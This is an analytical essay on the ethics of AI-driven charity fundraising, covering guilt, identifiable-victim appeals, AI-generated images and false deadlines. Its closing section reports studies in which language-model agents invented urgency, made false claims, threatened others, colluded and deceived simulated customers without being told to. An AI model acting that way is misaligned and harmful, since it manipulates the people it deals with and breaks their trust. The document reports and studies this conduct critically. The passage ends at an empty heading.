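Fundraisers have their own theories of what they owe and to whom. *Normative fundraising ethics* (MacQuillin, 2022) identified 14 of them. *Fundraising Ethics* (MacQuillin and Sargeant, 2018) tested the main ones by asking whether it is acceptable to leave donors feeling guilty if they refuse.

| School | Fundraising is ethical when it | Verdict on guilt |
|---|---|---|
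| Trustism | Protects public trust | No, because it would erode trust |
| Donorcentrism, for the sake of income | Puts donors' wishes first, provided this maximises lasting income | No, because guilty donors would give less over time |
| Donorcentrism, as a duty | Puts donors' wishes first, whatever this raises | No |
| Service of philanthropy | Brings meaning to a donor's giving | No |
| Rights-balancing | Balances the duty to ask on beneficiaries' behalf with donors' relevant rights | Possibly |

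Trustism and the income version of donorcentrism forbid guilt only if it does long-term damage. In SOFII's *Fundraising ethics part two*, MacQuillin says that a trust-based objection to contacting donors without their consent would need evidence that the practice lowered trust and that income fell as a result. Both theories also have trouble with hidden tactics, which can't reduce trust until someone discovers them. This is a serious weakness when software tuned on results can adopt a tactic its operator hasn't noticed.

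Treating donorcentrism as a duty avoids that problem, but donors' wishes can't settle everything. A charity that gave those wishes complete priority might hardly ask for money at all. Cherian Koshy, a fundraiser who founded an AI company for charities, points out in the Chartered Institute of Fundraising's *Do fundraisers have a duty to their beneficiaries?* that nobody thinks a donor should be able to direct a gift to their own benefit.

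The idea of serving philanthropy comes from the American fundraiser Hank Rosso, who thought fundraising was justified when it invited people to make gifts that add meaning to their lives. MacQuillin and Sargeant infer that a gift made under pressure can't be meaningful and that guilt can never contribute to a donor's wellbeing. This goes too far, because the former patient who forgot her $100 pledge may well feel better for having paid it. Margaret finds meaning in Tom's recliner although the system used her grief to sell her the idea, so a gift can be meaningful even when the appeal that led to it was wrong.

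### Balancing donors' rights against beneficiaries'

MacQuillin directs Rogare, a fundraising think tank that objects to these theories because they leave out the people the money is for. UK Fundraising's *Rogare presents new theory of fundraising ethics* (2016) quotes Rogare's original alternative, which requires fundraisers to balance their duty to seek support for beneficiaries with donors' right not to face undue pressure. A campaign that keeps asking people who have asked not to be contacted fails to strike this balance. A regulation that stops charities from approaching large numbers of donors also fails if it significantly harms beneficiaries.

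MacQuillin and Sargeant later widened the donor's side of the balance to include any relevant right. They suggest that making people feel guilty might be justified in an emergency appeal if the money did enough good. They deny that this permits every tactic that raises more money, and they expect the balance to usually favour the donor.

The theory's main merit is that it considers the people who may go without when a charity asks less. Regulators can easily miss them because their focus groups are unlikely to include them. MacQuillin and Sargeant thought the British reforms that followed Olive Cooke's death, as first proposed, could have cost charities a fifth of their voluntary income.

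But the 2016 formula has a logical flaw. Undue pressure already means more pressure than the situation justifies, so if donors have a right not to face it, there is nothing left to balance. If what counts as undue instead depends on the balance, the right adds nothing. The later version avoids this wording but doesn't explain how much weight each side should get, a question MacQuillin and Sargeant leave to further research.

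MacQuillin and Sargeant report one attempt to find out what people mean by undue pressure. In focus groups for the Fundraising Regulator in 2017, members of the public objected to fundraisers who suggested a high amount and didn't adjust it during the conversation, used someone's personal life to provoke guilt, failed to listen, created obvious urgency or behaved like aggressive salespeople. MacQuillin and Sargeant respond that the British public shouldn't be the only voice. That is reasonable for policy, but the donor is still the best judge of when she has had enough. They also want research into what beneficiaries think of fundraising practices. Some beneficiaries may not want a charity to shame strangers on their behalf.

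A fair comparison would weigh what Margaret went through against what her own $34 a month achieves. The operator of an AI fundraiser is also tempted to weigh it against the total raised from thousands of donors, which is a mistake because any one donor's discomfort looks tiny beside that total.

### What the professional codes ask

*A Donor Bill of Rights* (1993), written by four American fundraising bodies, lists ten rights. Donors may expect charities to use gifts for the purposes they were given for, and to say whether the person asking is a volunteer, an employee or a hired solicitor. None of the rights concerns pressure, guilt or manipulation, though the last, a right to "prompt, truthful and forthright answers", may still help. If Margaret asked why she got a text in that particular week, the hospital would owe her the real reason, but she would only think to ask if she suspected that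 the timing was deliberate.

One of the four bodies, the Association of Fundraising Professionals (AFP), also has a binding code and can expel members who break it. The *AFP Code of Ethical Standards* (2023) tells members to value freedom of choice and to keep their communications accurate. Their primary responsibility under the code is to their own organisations, but they must also safeguard donors' interests. None of the standards mentions pressure or manipulation.

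The rule most relevant to AI may be the ban on members taking pay based on a percentage of the funds they raise. The ban applies to people, but tuning an AI fundraiser only on revenue creates much the same incentive as paying a person entirely on commission. A charity that accepts the reasons for the ban should hesitate to train software that way.

The guidelines in the association's *Code of Ethical Standards* (2024) are more specific. One example of unethical conduct is manipulating donors who are vulnerable because of age, illness or emotional impairment in order to gain a place in their wills or financial plans. The guidelines also advise against writing "Your contribution will save a life" where "You can help save a life" would be accurate. The association presents them as suggestions to guide thinking. The example about vulnerable donors does not cover a text asking a healthy adult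 for $50.

The strictest wording, in an international statement of principles that MacQuillin and Sargeant quote, required fundraisers to collect money "without the use of pressure, harassment, intimidation or coercion". Taken literally, this would forbid any request that made a donor feel awkward, whereas the British code forbids only undue pressure. National associations approved a revised statement in July 2018, as May (2018) reported in *International Statement of Ethical Principles approved at Summit*.

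### Guidance on AI that leaves manipulation undefined

*Artificial intelligence and fundraising ethics* (Koshy, ed., 2024), a research agenda for Rogare, discusses manipulation in two sentences. It warns that AI could make emotional manipulation more effective and that disadvantaged or vulnerable people could be disproportionately targeted, and it calls for robust safeguards. The agenda doesn't explain what emotional manipulation is, and none of its ten research topics mentions it. The warning appears under the heading of equity, so it is unclear whether a tactic that worked equally well on everyone would be a problem.

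The agenda is more helpful on pressure, pointing out that rules against undue pressure assume one human asking another. Under the British code, for instance, fundraisers must stop when someone indicates "by word or gesture" that they don't want to go on. A street fundraiser can see a person edging away, but in a text exchange the closest thing to a gesture is silence, which software may treat as a reason to send a reminder.

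Koshy also wants fundraisers to consider what AI can do for beneficiaries, and says that using it may sometimes be right from the beneficiaries' perspective even if it is less ethical from the donor's. The agenda lists failing to ask for a large enough gift as a possible wrong to beneficiaries. This comes close to the good-cause argument, and without a definition of manipulation it sets no clear limit. Koshy's team asked an early version of ChatGPT about fundraising ethics, and its answers drew on professional codes and donors' interests but neglected beneficiaries. Today's models are far more capable, but a better grasp of the theory wouldn't settle how much weight to give donors and beneficiaries.

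Fundraising.AI, a volunteer group, published a separate framework in July 2023. NonProfit PRO's *Fundraising.AI to Lead the Nonprofit Sector With Artificial Intelligence Best Practices* reports that the group produced it within three months and that 92 experts were eager to help. Co-founder Nathan Chappell told UK Fundraising (2023) that protecting trust was "the single greatest imperative" for charities. The framework's ten principles cover privacy and security, data ethics, bias, accountability and transparency, continuous learning, collaboration, legal compliance, social impact, sustainability and fit with the charity's mission.

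None of these headings names manipulation or pressure. *Getting AI Right* (2025), a Chronicle of Philanthropy article by a co-founder of the group, advises charities to choose tools that respond to donors "without relying on intrusive or manipulative tactics", but doesn't specify those tactics. Koshy's agenda notes that the framework's principles are deliberately general, to start a discussion. The Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* tells British charities to monitor chatbots and voicebots that work without immediate supervision, but doesn't mention manipulation. An auditor using any of these documents would have to find a definition of manipulation elsewhere.

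### Twenty percent more for malaria nets

Suppose a malaria charity has 10,000 donors who give $50 a year on average. Its AI fundraiser learns to detect when a donor feels ashamed of something unrelated, such as forgetting a grandchild's birthday, and asks for money that evening because people in that mood give more. Every sentence it writes is true. Income rises by 20%, or $100,000 a year, enough to buy 20,000 mosquito nets at $5 each. When the charity describes the practice to a sample of donors without admitting to it, most say they would resent it.

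The law might well allow this. The messages contain no false statement, each donor loses about $10, and a bad evening is unlikely to be the kind of misfortune that legislators had in mind. Most of the professional codes don't clearly forbid it. The transparency principle in the Fundraising.AI framework, under which donors should understand how AI uses their data, might forbid it, but a vague line in a privacy policy could appear to satisfy that principle.

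Under trustism, if exposure would cost the charity $400,000 in future gifts, the tactic pays as long as the chance of exposure stays below 25%. This strangely implies that the charity could make its conduct more ethical by hiding it better. Donorcentrism as a duty forbids the tactic outright. Rights-balancing could permit or forbid it, but requires the charity to consider the children who would have slept under those nets. Their parents could fairly complain that the charity gave up the money to spare donors an annoyance most of them would never have felt.

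But donors have a complaint beyond annoyance. Secretly reading someone's letters wrongs them even if they never find out, and the charity wrongs its donors in the same way. It could instead tell donors what the system does and let them refuse it. Suppose it would still raise $40,000 of the extra income. The dispute is then about the other $60,000, or 12,000 nets, which donors would pay for only as long as they didn't know how the charity was getting the money.

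To keep that $60,000, the charity would have to believe that a good enough cause entitles it to overrule its donors in secret. That might be true in a famine with no other source of money. But if charities regularly raised money this way, the tactic would be open to every charity with an AI fundraiser, nearly all of which believe in their causes, and the same people would get requests from all of them on their worst evenings. The malaria charity should give up the tactic, even though some children will probably die as a result.

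## Appeals built on one identified victim

If the malaria charity stops asking donors on their worst evenings, it still has to decide what to show in its appeals, and most charities would choose a child. Fundraisers have long believed that people give more to one named person than to a larger group they know only from statistics. Psychologists call this reported tendency the identifiable-victim effect. The usual example is Jessica McClure, who fell down a well in Texas in 1987 at 18 months old. The public sent more than $700,000 for her, though thousands of children die in car accidents every year without attracting similar donations.

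An AI fundraiser can exploit the effect more precisely than a printed leaflet, because it can choose a different child for each donor and learn which children bring in the most money.

### A name, a picture and a single person

Jessica was a single victim, and people knew her name and had seen her picture. To find out what matters, Small and Loewenstein tested a much weaker kind of identification in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). They asked people to help the charity Habitat for Humanity build a house for a needy family. Some people read that the charity had already selected the family, and others that it would do so later. Neither group learned anything else about the family, but people gave more when it had already been selected.

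In an early study, *The "identified victim" effect*, Kogut and Ritov compared donations to a single child with donations to a group of eight. Some participants got identifying details, mainly a picture, and others did not. The details considerably increased donations to the single child, but this effect largely disappeared for the group.

The best-known experiment on the effect combined all three features. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) approached 121 people sitting alone in a university student centre in Pennsylvania. Each filled in an unrelated survey, received five one-dollar bills and read a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave statistics, including that food shortages affected more than three million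 children in Malawi. People then sealed whatever they wanted to give in an envelope. They gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after the statistics.

Half the participants had first read a paragraph explaining that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. In this half, people gave an average of $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistics. Learning about the bias had narrowed the gap only by reducing gifts to Rokia. "Insight, in this situation, seems to breed callousness", the researchers wrote. In a second experiment with 99 people, it made no difference whether they read that donors give more to individuals or less to statistics, which suggests that the wording of the lesson did not cause the effect.

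In another experiment, people answered questions before they saw the letter. Some did sums, and others described their feelings about words such as "baby".

| What people did first | Average gift after one child's story | Average gift after statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing related to giving | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Read about the identifiable-victim effect | $1.36 | $1.26 |
| Described their feelings | $2.34 | $1.45 |
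| Did sums | $1.19 | $1.54 |

These results fit the researchers' theory that a single child arouses sympathy and that careful thought weakens that sympathy. But in the first experiment, people who read about Rokia did not report significantly stronger feelings than people who read the statistics. Rokia's letter also said that a gift would change her life for the better, while the other letter listed hunger and displacement on a scale that $5 could hardly affect. People may have given more to Rokia because they thought the money would achieve more.

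### How strong the effect is now

Later evidence for the effect is much weaker. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons from many experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying the victim and helping, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.10. That is about a tenth of a standard deviation. If gifts varied as much as they did in the Rokia experiment, identifying the victim would raise the average gift by about 20 cents, compared with $1.66 in that experiment.

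The correlation was 0.10 when the identified victim was a single person and slightly negative when it was a group. It was 0.07 in experiments that used a picture and 0.01 in those that gave just a name or an age, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

Even the average of 0.05 is probably too high. The three studies best able to detect a small effect found almost nothing, and one of them, with 12,802 participants, found a correlation of 0.004. Journals are more likely to publish small studies if the results are striking, which inflates the average. Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed the data to allow for this and got an estimate of 0.002, which would be worth less than a cent in the Rokia experiment. Their own version of that experiment first appeared in 2023, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists it as a failed replication with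 an estimated effect of zero.

Other researchers repeated Kogut and Ritov's comparison with 1,835 Americans. People were willing to give about the same to one child as to eight, with or without names and pictures. The money was imaginary, and nobody could offer more than $5, so the test may have missed some differences.

*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* suggests why fundraisers might still trust such stories. Pictures and descriptions of a child made people feel more but did not make them more willing to give. In one experiment, participants read either a description of a hospital's work or a personal letter from the parents of a child with cancer. The letter aroused more emotion, but its readers were willing to give less. A fundraiser who sees a story move donors may wrongly conclude that it is raising money.

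*New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues in Amsterdam, who looked for findings about giving that hold up when tested again. The identifiable-victim effect had failed in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. An earlier overview of 21 systematic reviews listed emphasising individual beneficiaries among the best-supported ways to increase donations, but Bekkers and his colleagues warn that summaries of published studies probably overstate effects.

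Meier's *Compassion for all*, a study of the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, found that campaigns for larger groups of victims raised more money. Visitors to the site see many campaigns side by side. Meier (2025) notes in *The Compassion Fade Effect* that people in earlier laboratory studies preferred larger groups when they compared requests this way, but smaller groups when they saw a single request. A text from an AI fundraiser usually arrives alone, so the GoFundMe result may not apply to it.

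On present evidence, naming and picturing one person probably adds very little to the average gift. This should not reassure operators of AI fundraisers too much, because most of the experiments compared only one or two stories with one set of facts. Software that tries two hundred stories on ten thousand donors might find a few children whose stories raise far more than the rest.

### Exploiting a bias or correcting one

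If the malaria charity finds such a story, a critic could argue that using it manipulates donors because it moves them with details unrelated to need. Knowing a child's name or seeing her alone in a photograph doesn't change how hungry she is or how much her treatment costs. On Noggle's account, the appeal would be manipulative if the sender knew this and still wanted those details to influence donors more than they should. The people who gave less to Rokia after learning about the effect may have been rejecting its influence.

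Misplaced sympathy can also waste resources. Loewenstein and Small point out that Americans donated so much blood after the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a large surplus went to waste. They suggest that the surge in donations after the Indian Ocean tsunami may have reduced giving to people left destitute by an earthquake in Pakistan a few months later.

Defenders of these appeals reply that the mistake is how weakly people respond to large numbers. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this psychic numbing in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, an essay on why people ignore genocide. Each of three million hungry children is a child like Rokia, and a reader who feels nothing at the figure has understood less than one who feels sorry for her. On this view, a story helps donors give each child's suffering its proper weight, as the vivid description of starving children does in Noggle's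 example.

Small and colleagues partly support this reply. They argue that nobody can say the readers of Rokia's story gave too much, because there is no correct amount to give. They also suggest that a poster child may be a second-best solution, since sympathy for one person misdirects some money but may increase total aid. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, people with greater empathic ability often made more effective and even-handed choices about helping others, although this was a correlation.

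The two sides disagree about what donors would do if they properly understood both the story and the numbers. Small and colleagues came closest to testing this when they showed 159 people Rokia's story, the statistics or both. People gave an average of $2.38 after seeing the story alone, $1.14 after the statistics alone and $1.43 after both. A critic of these appeals can argue that the numbers corrected an overreaction to the story. The numbers could also have dulled people's sympathy for Rokia, since nothing in the statistics made her less hungry.

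The reply is awkward for charities, because if the story is meant to make people feel the weight of a large number, the appeal has to include the number. *BAIT* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can find triggers of bias in news, uses a similar rule. It counts a personal story as a trigger when it replaces the wider evidence, but not when the two appear together. An auditor could easily apply this rule to a transcript.

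Gifts to Rokia fell by 40% when people also saw the statistics, but this is poor evidence that adding figures would cost a charity money now, because the original effect has replicated very badly. In a 2026 review, Hornsey, Spence and Chapman found that changing how effective a charity appeared to be had little average effect on giving in experiments, with a correlation of 0.03 and an interval that included zero.

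### Three children at one clinic

Suppose the malaria charity also runs a clinic. Of every 1,000 children it treats, 980 recover at home after three days of tablets, and 20 become so ill that they need hospital care and a blood transfusion. The charity could tell donors about any of three children.

Joseph, who is six, had a fever, took his tablets and missed a week of school. His story is true and typical. It might move a donor partly because he has a name, but a donor who assumes the other children are like him will be right about nearly all of them. The critic therefore has little to object to. The defence that one child's story overcomes numbness to large numbers also works well here, because imagining a thousand children like Joseph gives a fairly accurate picture of what the clinic does.

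Amina was unconscious for two days and needed three transfusions. Her story is just as true, but a donor who generalises from it will think that most of the clinic's patients nearly die and that a gift pays mainly for hospital care. The defence fails here because the donor is generalising from an unusual case. The appeal may also be unlawful, since its net impression could be false even if every sentence is accurate. The charity can solve the problem by adding that most children recover at home and that Amina was one of the few who did not. If those few hospital cases took up most of the clinic's budget, her story would be a fairer guide to what donations pay for.

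Staff invented Grace from the records of five patients. A composite like her can be more representative than Amina, but it can also combine the worst misfortunes of several families in one person. If one patient in ten has lost a parent, one in ten lives more than a day's walk from the clinic and one in ten has had malaria four times, and these misfortunes are unrelated, only one patient in a thousand has suffered all three. Unless the appeal clearly labels Grace as an illustration, donors will also believe she is a real girl and may hope to hear that she has recovered. The label lets them decide how much her story should move them.

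Software tuned on revenue is likely to favour Amina. If the charity gives its AI fundraiser 200 true case histories and lets it learn from the results, the software may soon stop mentioning children like Joseph, without writing a false sentence. An auditor who read the messages one at a time would find nothing wrong. The auditor would see the problem only by counting cases across all the messages, for example if 2% of patients needed a hospital but 60% of the appeals featured one who did.

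### Pictures of people who don't exist

Generative AI lets a charity illustrate an appeal without photographing anyone. In November 2022, Furniture Bank, a Toronto charity that gives donated furniture to people coming out of crisis, sent donors a postcard with AI-generated images of families in bare homes. The campaign was called "The Picture Isn't Real, But The Reality Is".

Dan Kershaw of Furniture Bank explains in *Compared to What?* that outsiders can't see a lack of furniture because it is hidden inside people's homes. He argues that to photograph it, the charity would have had to take cameras into those homes when people were at their lowest. Fundraisers call pictures that shock donors with other people's misery "poverty porn". Furniture Bank asks in *#AIForGood* how a charity could ethically get parents to pose for photos of their children sleeping on piles of clothes.

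This is a serious argument, because someone who needs a bed from a charity may find it hard to refuse when the charity asks for a photograph, and the picture may stay online long after the family has recovered. With a generated image, the charity doesn't have to ask. Furniture Bank was also unusually honest about its pictures, since the campaign's name made clear that they weren't real.

The second half of the name, however, is a factual claim that the pictures can't support. A photograph is some evidence that a child slept on that floor, while a generated image shows only what someone asked for. According to Furniture Bank's *The reality behind closed doors*, staff took key words from clients' experiences, such as "bare walls" and "children doing homework on the floor". The images are therefore composites, and donors need other evidence that people live like this, such as the share of clients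 who arrive without beds. A real photograph of an empty room would also have protected the family's privacy.

Rogare took up the case in *The Ethics of Using AI in Fundraising*, asking whether the images had resolved the dilemma or exposed new ethical problems. One such problem is that an image can demean a group without showing any real member of it. Herrero and Concannon, in *Toward a Framework for Responsible AI in Storytelling for Nonprofit Fundraising*, warn that AI models can reproduce and amplify the stereotypes in their training data. A model trained on decades of shocking appeals may produce more of them, and because the children and parents shown aren't real, they can't object to how they are portrayed.

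Later reports suggest that this has happened. Briefly's *Charities Using AI-Generated Photos of Starving Children to Raise Money* describes a Guardian investigation into leading aid organisations' use of synthetic pictures of poverty, hunger and violence. Arsenii Alenichev of the Institute of Tropical Medicine told the newspaper that the images copied "the visual grammar of poverty", with empty plates and cracked earth. He calls them "poverty porn 2.0". These charities may have spared real people from posing, but they still used the kind of image that Furniture Bank said it wanted to avoid.

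In *The AI Dilemma*, Jumbert (2024) describes the backlash Amnesty International faced for using AI-generated images of protesters in Colombia, even though it had labeled them as such. Amnesty's work depends on people believing its evidence of abuses, so it has more to lose from invented images than a furniture charity does. Jumbert worries that such images could weaken public trust in what is real.

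Most of the British public opposes charities using AI to invent beneficiaries. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,097 people, published in November. In the survey, 69% opposed charities using AI to create fictional stories or images of the types of people they help, and only 12% found it acceptable. Opposition fell to 44%, with 31% in favour, when the AI wrote stories based on the real experiences of people the charity had helped and somebody checked the content.

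The gap suggests that many people care whether the story is about a real person, though the human check may explain part of it. The survey is less informative about campaigns like Furniture Bank's, because the wording Civil Society reports doesn't mention a label or the privacy of real clients. The survey also doesn't show whether people would object as much to a composite written by a human.

Unless someone checks its stories, an AI fundraiser that sends its own messages doesn't meet even the condition that 31% accepted. *Wise Giving Wednesday* describes an American survey in which 55% of participants said an appeal with AI-generated images would discourage them from giving if they knew that no staff member had verified it.

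### When an AI fundraiser may tell someone's story

A charity can reasonably let an AI fundraiser tell a story about one person on four conditions:

1. The person exists, or the message makes clear that the person is invented.
2. The case is typical of what gifts pay for, or the message explains that it isn't.
3. A real person has agreed to this use of the story, or a parent has agreed on a child's behalf.
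4. The gift does what the story implies it will do.

Where deception law applies, it already supports the first, second and fourth conditions. Getting the patient's consent is a separate duty that the charity owes to the patient, because a donor can know the whole truth about a patient who never agreed to appear.

The first condition allows a charity to change a real patient's name or leave out her village, as long as it tells donors so, but it doesn't allow the software to invent missing details. Herrero and Concannon note that language models can produce plausible falsehoods, and an AI fundraiser that has read about Joseph and Amina in the same newsletter could easily mix up their stories and say that Joseph had a transfusion. The safest rule is to let the system choose among approved accounts of real people but not rewrite them. For an invented person, the label should appear with the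 story, where donors will see it, even if it makes some of them less willing to give. A system that speaks as the child needs even more caution.

A charity should wait until a patient's treatment is over before asking for consent to use her story. It should make clear that refusing won't affect any future help, and show her the words and pictures it wants to use. If she agreed to a paragraph in a newsletter, she has not agreed to let software retell her illness in thousands of private conversations. She should also be able to withdraw her consent later, though staff can then only delete her story from the system's material, not recall messages already sent. A child whose parents agreed when he was six may feel differently at sixteen, so the charity should stop using his story after a few years unless he agrees to its continued use.

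Rokia's letter shows how easily an appeal can fail the fourth condition. People read that any money they donated "will go to Rokia", but the money went to Save the Children. The letter also promised that donations would relieve a food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, although Rokia lived in Mali, West Africa. The researchers had taken her description from the charity's website, and an AI fundraiser that draws on web pages could just as easily copy a promise like that. An appeal could instead say "Your gift will help treat children like Joseph", which is nearly as short and could be true.

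A donor who has read about Joseph may write back months later to ask how he is. Donors seldom asked this in response to printed appeals, but an AI fundraiser should expect it. If the charity has recent news and the family is happy to share it, the system can pass it on. Otherwise it should say that it doesn't know. It shouldn't invent good news, such as that Joseph is top of his class, even though donors who hear good news tend to give again.

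## Urgency, deadlines and scarcity

Joseph's story gives a donor a reason to help children with malaria, but not to do it today. Fundraisers and sellers often supply that reason with a deadline or a warning that stocks are low. Whether "Please give by Friday" is useful information or a lie depends on what would happen to a gift made on Saturday.

### Four kinds of urgency

Some deadlines exist whether or not anyone mentions them. If the rains begin in June and mosquito nets take two months to arrive, a malaria charity needs the money by the end of March. American donors who want to deduct a gift from this year's taxable income must make it by 31 December. Advice for fundraisers in Philanthropy Daily gives the example of a shelter that needs 500 warm coats before the weather turns cold. Even a real deadline can mislead someone it doesn't affect. The end of the tax year doesn't matter to a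 donor who won't claim a deduction, and an earthquake doesn't make a gift urgent if the charity will spend it on rebuilding in two years' time.

An operator can also choose a deadline and keep it, as when a shop ends a sale on Sunday and raises its prices on Monday. The date is arbitrary, but customers who wait do pay more. If the shop restarts the sale on Monday, it has not kept the deadline.

Other messages, such as "Act now" or "We really need your help", sound urgent but contain no deadline. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), a paper on using AI models to judge other models' answers, gives the example of a model that is asked which programming course to take. The model has instructions to hint that places "tend to fill quickly" without definitely claiming that they are scarce. Such hints are hard to disprove because they contain no date or number to check.

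AI sales agents blur the line between deadlines that operators keep and deadlines they don't, because an agent can set a separate deadline for each customer. Suppose an agent offers a customer a discount until six o'clock, withdraws it at six, and makes the same offer again the next morning. The agent kept its deadline, but the customer would have gained nothing by hurrying. Whether the customer would lose anything by waiting is therefore a better test of a deadline than whether the agent keeps it.

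### How urgency affects a decision

A deadline gives buyers less time to compare prices. Suppose a shop offers a $900 sofa for $850 "today only", and a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that another shop sells it for $750. If the deadline is real, she would pay $870 on average by looking around first, so buying now is better. If the $850 price will still be there tomorrow, she would pay only $830 on average by looking around. A false deadline that makes her buy at once costs her $20 on average, even though she reasoned well from what the shop told her.

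Urgency also works through fear of loss. People tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it, so a discount that is about to disappear can seem more attractive than the same discount with no time limit.

A deadline can also keep people from forgetting to give. Many donors who mean to give put it off and never do, and a deadline may help them follow through. This is the best defence of deadlines in charitable appeals, and researchers have tested it.

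### Deadlines in charitable appeals

*Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving* (2014) describes an experiment in which the economists Mette Damgaard and Christina Gravert worked with DanChurchAid, a large Danish charity, to contact about 62,000 previous donors. Every message promised that an anonymous donor would add a fixed sum, 10 kroner (about $2) in emails and 5 kroner in texts, for each person who gave before a deadline. The money came from the researchers' own funds, and they added it only for gifts that arrived in time, so the deadlines were enforced even though they had been chosen for the experiment.

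| Deadline in the email | People | Gifts | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | About 8,700 | 31 | 169 kroner |
| 10 days | About 8,700 | 30 | 182 kroner |
| 10 days, with a reminder | About 8,700 | 46 | 349 kroner |
| 34 days | About 2,900 | 9 | 417 kroner |

The length of the deadline did not significantly affect how many people gave, by email or by text. Most donors gave almost immediately. In the text group with the longest deadline, only 11% of gifts came after the first three days, and none came in the last two weeks.

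Short deadlines drove people away. About 3% of those who got a text with a short deadline asked to leave the list, compared with 1.5% of those who had a month. The email reminder, sent three days before the deadline, raised the share who gave by about half but also raised the share who unsubscribed by 1.6 percentage points, or about eight people for every extra gift. Damgaard and Gravert could not tell whether these departures reduced giving in the long run. An AI fundraiser that learns only from gifts would register the reminder as a success despite the unsubscribes.

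The economists published a later version in 2017, without the reminder group. Their university's summary of it, Aarhus BSS's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money*, emphasises that people gave larger sums when they had longer. The evidence for this is thin. In the 2014 version, only nine people in the 34-day email group gave anything. The same paper also lists their combined gifts as 1,650 kroner. That would be an average of 183 kroner instead of 417, and 183 is hardly more than the average in the groups with short deadlines. Donors who replied by text could give only a fixed 25 kroner, so their gifts can't show whether people give larger sums when they have longer.

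Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) found a different pattern when they invited people to complete an online survey that earned money for charity. The response was highest with no deadline, lower with a one-week deadline, and lowest with a one-month deadline. People given a month may have felt free to put the task off. Answering a survey takes time rather than money, but neither experiment gives a charity much reason to expect more gifts with a short deadline than with none.

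### Countdowns, stock warnings and political emails

Online shops use deadlines heavily, and many are false. For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur and colleagues (2019) used software to visit about 53,000 product pages on 11,000 shopping websites, add items to baskets and proceed towards checkout. They found 393 countdown timers. To see which were false, they revisited the sites every four hours for five days. In 157 cases, or 40%, the timer restarted with the same offer or the offer remained available after the timer ran out. They also found 88 messages announcing that a sale would end soon without giving a date.

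The software also found 632 low-stock messages, but the researchers could prove only 17 false. Sixteen of the 17 sites reduced the stock figure on a fixed schedule, and one generated it at random. Eight of the 17 used add-ons from other companies. The true number of false warnings may be much higher, because the researchers set aside every site where the stock figure stayed the same between visits. One shop told visitors that they had "just missed" items that had been out of stock for days.

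A low-stock warning can mislead even when the number is right. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) cites a consumer group's finding that travel sites made hotels seem nearly full by reporting how few rooms of some obscure type were left. It also describes sites that detect which product someone is looking for and then advertise a fake limited-time sale on it. Generative AI makes more elaborate stories easier to produce. ABC News found at least three similar online hat shops with AI-generated pictures of their supposed owners, each said to be retiring after decades in business and needing to clear his stock. A representative of one shop, George's Caps, didn't answer when asked whether George was a real person.

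In political fundraising, thousands of organisations compete for the same inboxes. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (2023), also co-written by Mathur, examined more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and groups in the 2020 US election cycle. It measured six tactics for getting people to open a message. Three deceived people through how the email appeared in the inbox, for example by making it look like part of an existing conversation, and the median active sender used these in 5% of emails. The other three, such as sensational clickbait, played on curiosity or pressured people without directly deceiving them, and the median sender used these in 37% of emails.

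These figures concern opening emails, so they don't measure how many deadlines were false. But the newsletter Yello describes one campaign email in which a number, apparently a count of donations, began ticking down when the recipient opened it. The study also found that senders tested different versions on different people and used the results to refine their tactics. In 2026, MPR News reported that urgent political appeals were still out "in full force".

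### AI agents that invent urgency

Language models sometimes use false urgency without being told to. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Google DeepMind counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, including false urgency or scarcity, in conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was told to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive. False urgency was less common than appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups, which were the most common cues.

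An agent may behave worse when it is under pressure itself. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) had 13 models run competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The models' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade dishonesty. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another, 12.6% contained a false claim, manipulation (including artificial urgency), a threat or an attempt at collusion. The odds of an email containing one of these were 1.58 times as high when stock was low, which would raise a rate of 12.6% to about 19%. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand market, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107 when researchers gave AI sellers sales targets and deadlines. The agents also made about a third more deals, so part of the increase came from more trading.

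These agents dealt with other software rather than with donors or shoppers, but the results still give operators a reason not to tell an AI fundraiser that it must raise another $40,000 by the end of the month. The AI may present that deadline to donors as if it applied to them.

Models differ widely in how often they deceive customers. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) put 18 models in customer-service roles with a business reason to deny people what they were owed, but no instruction to lie. The researchers first confirmed that each model knew the right answer. GPT-5.5 made no false claims in the scored conversations, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half. Among the 11 models that lied most, about 18% of lies succeeded with simulated customers who began with little trust, compared with 58% for those who began with a lot.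 A donor who has received accurate messages for a year is more like the trusting customers. The researchers did not check for invented deadlines, but a model that makes up refund policies could easily invent a closing date too.

### Matching gifts

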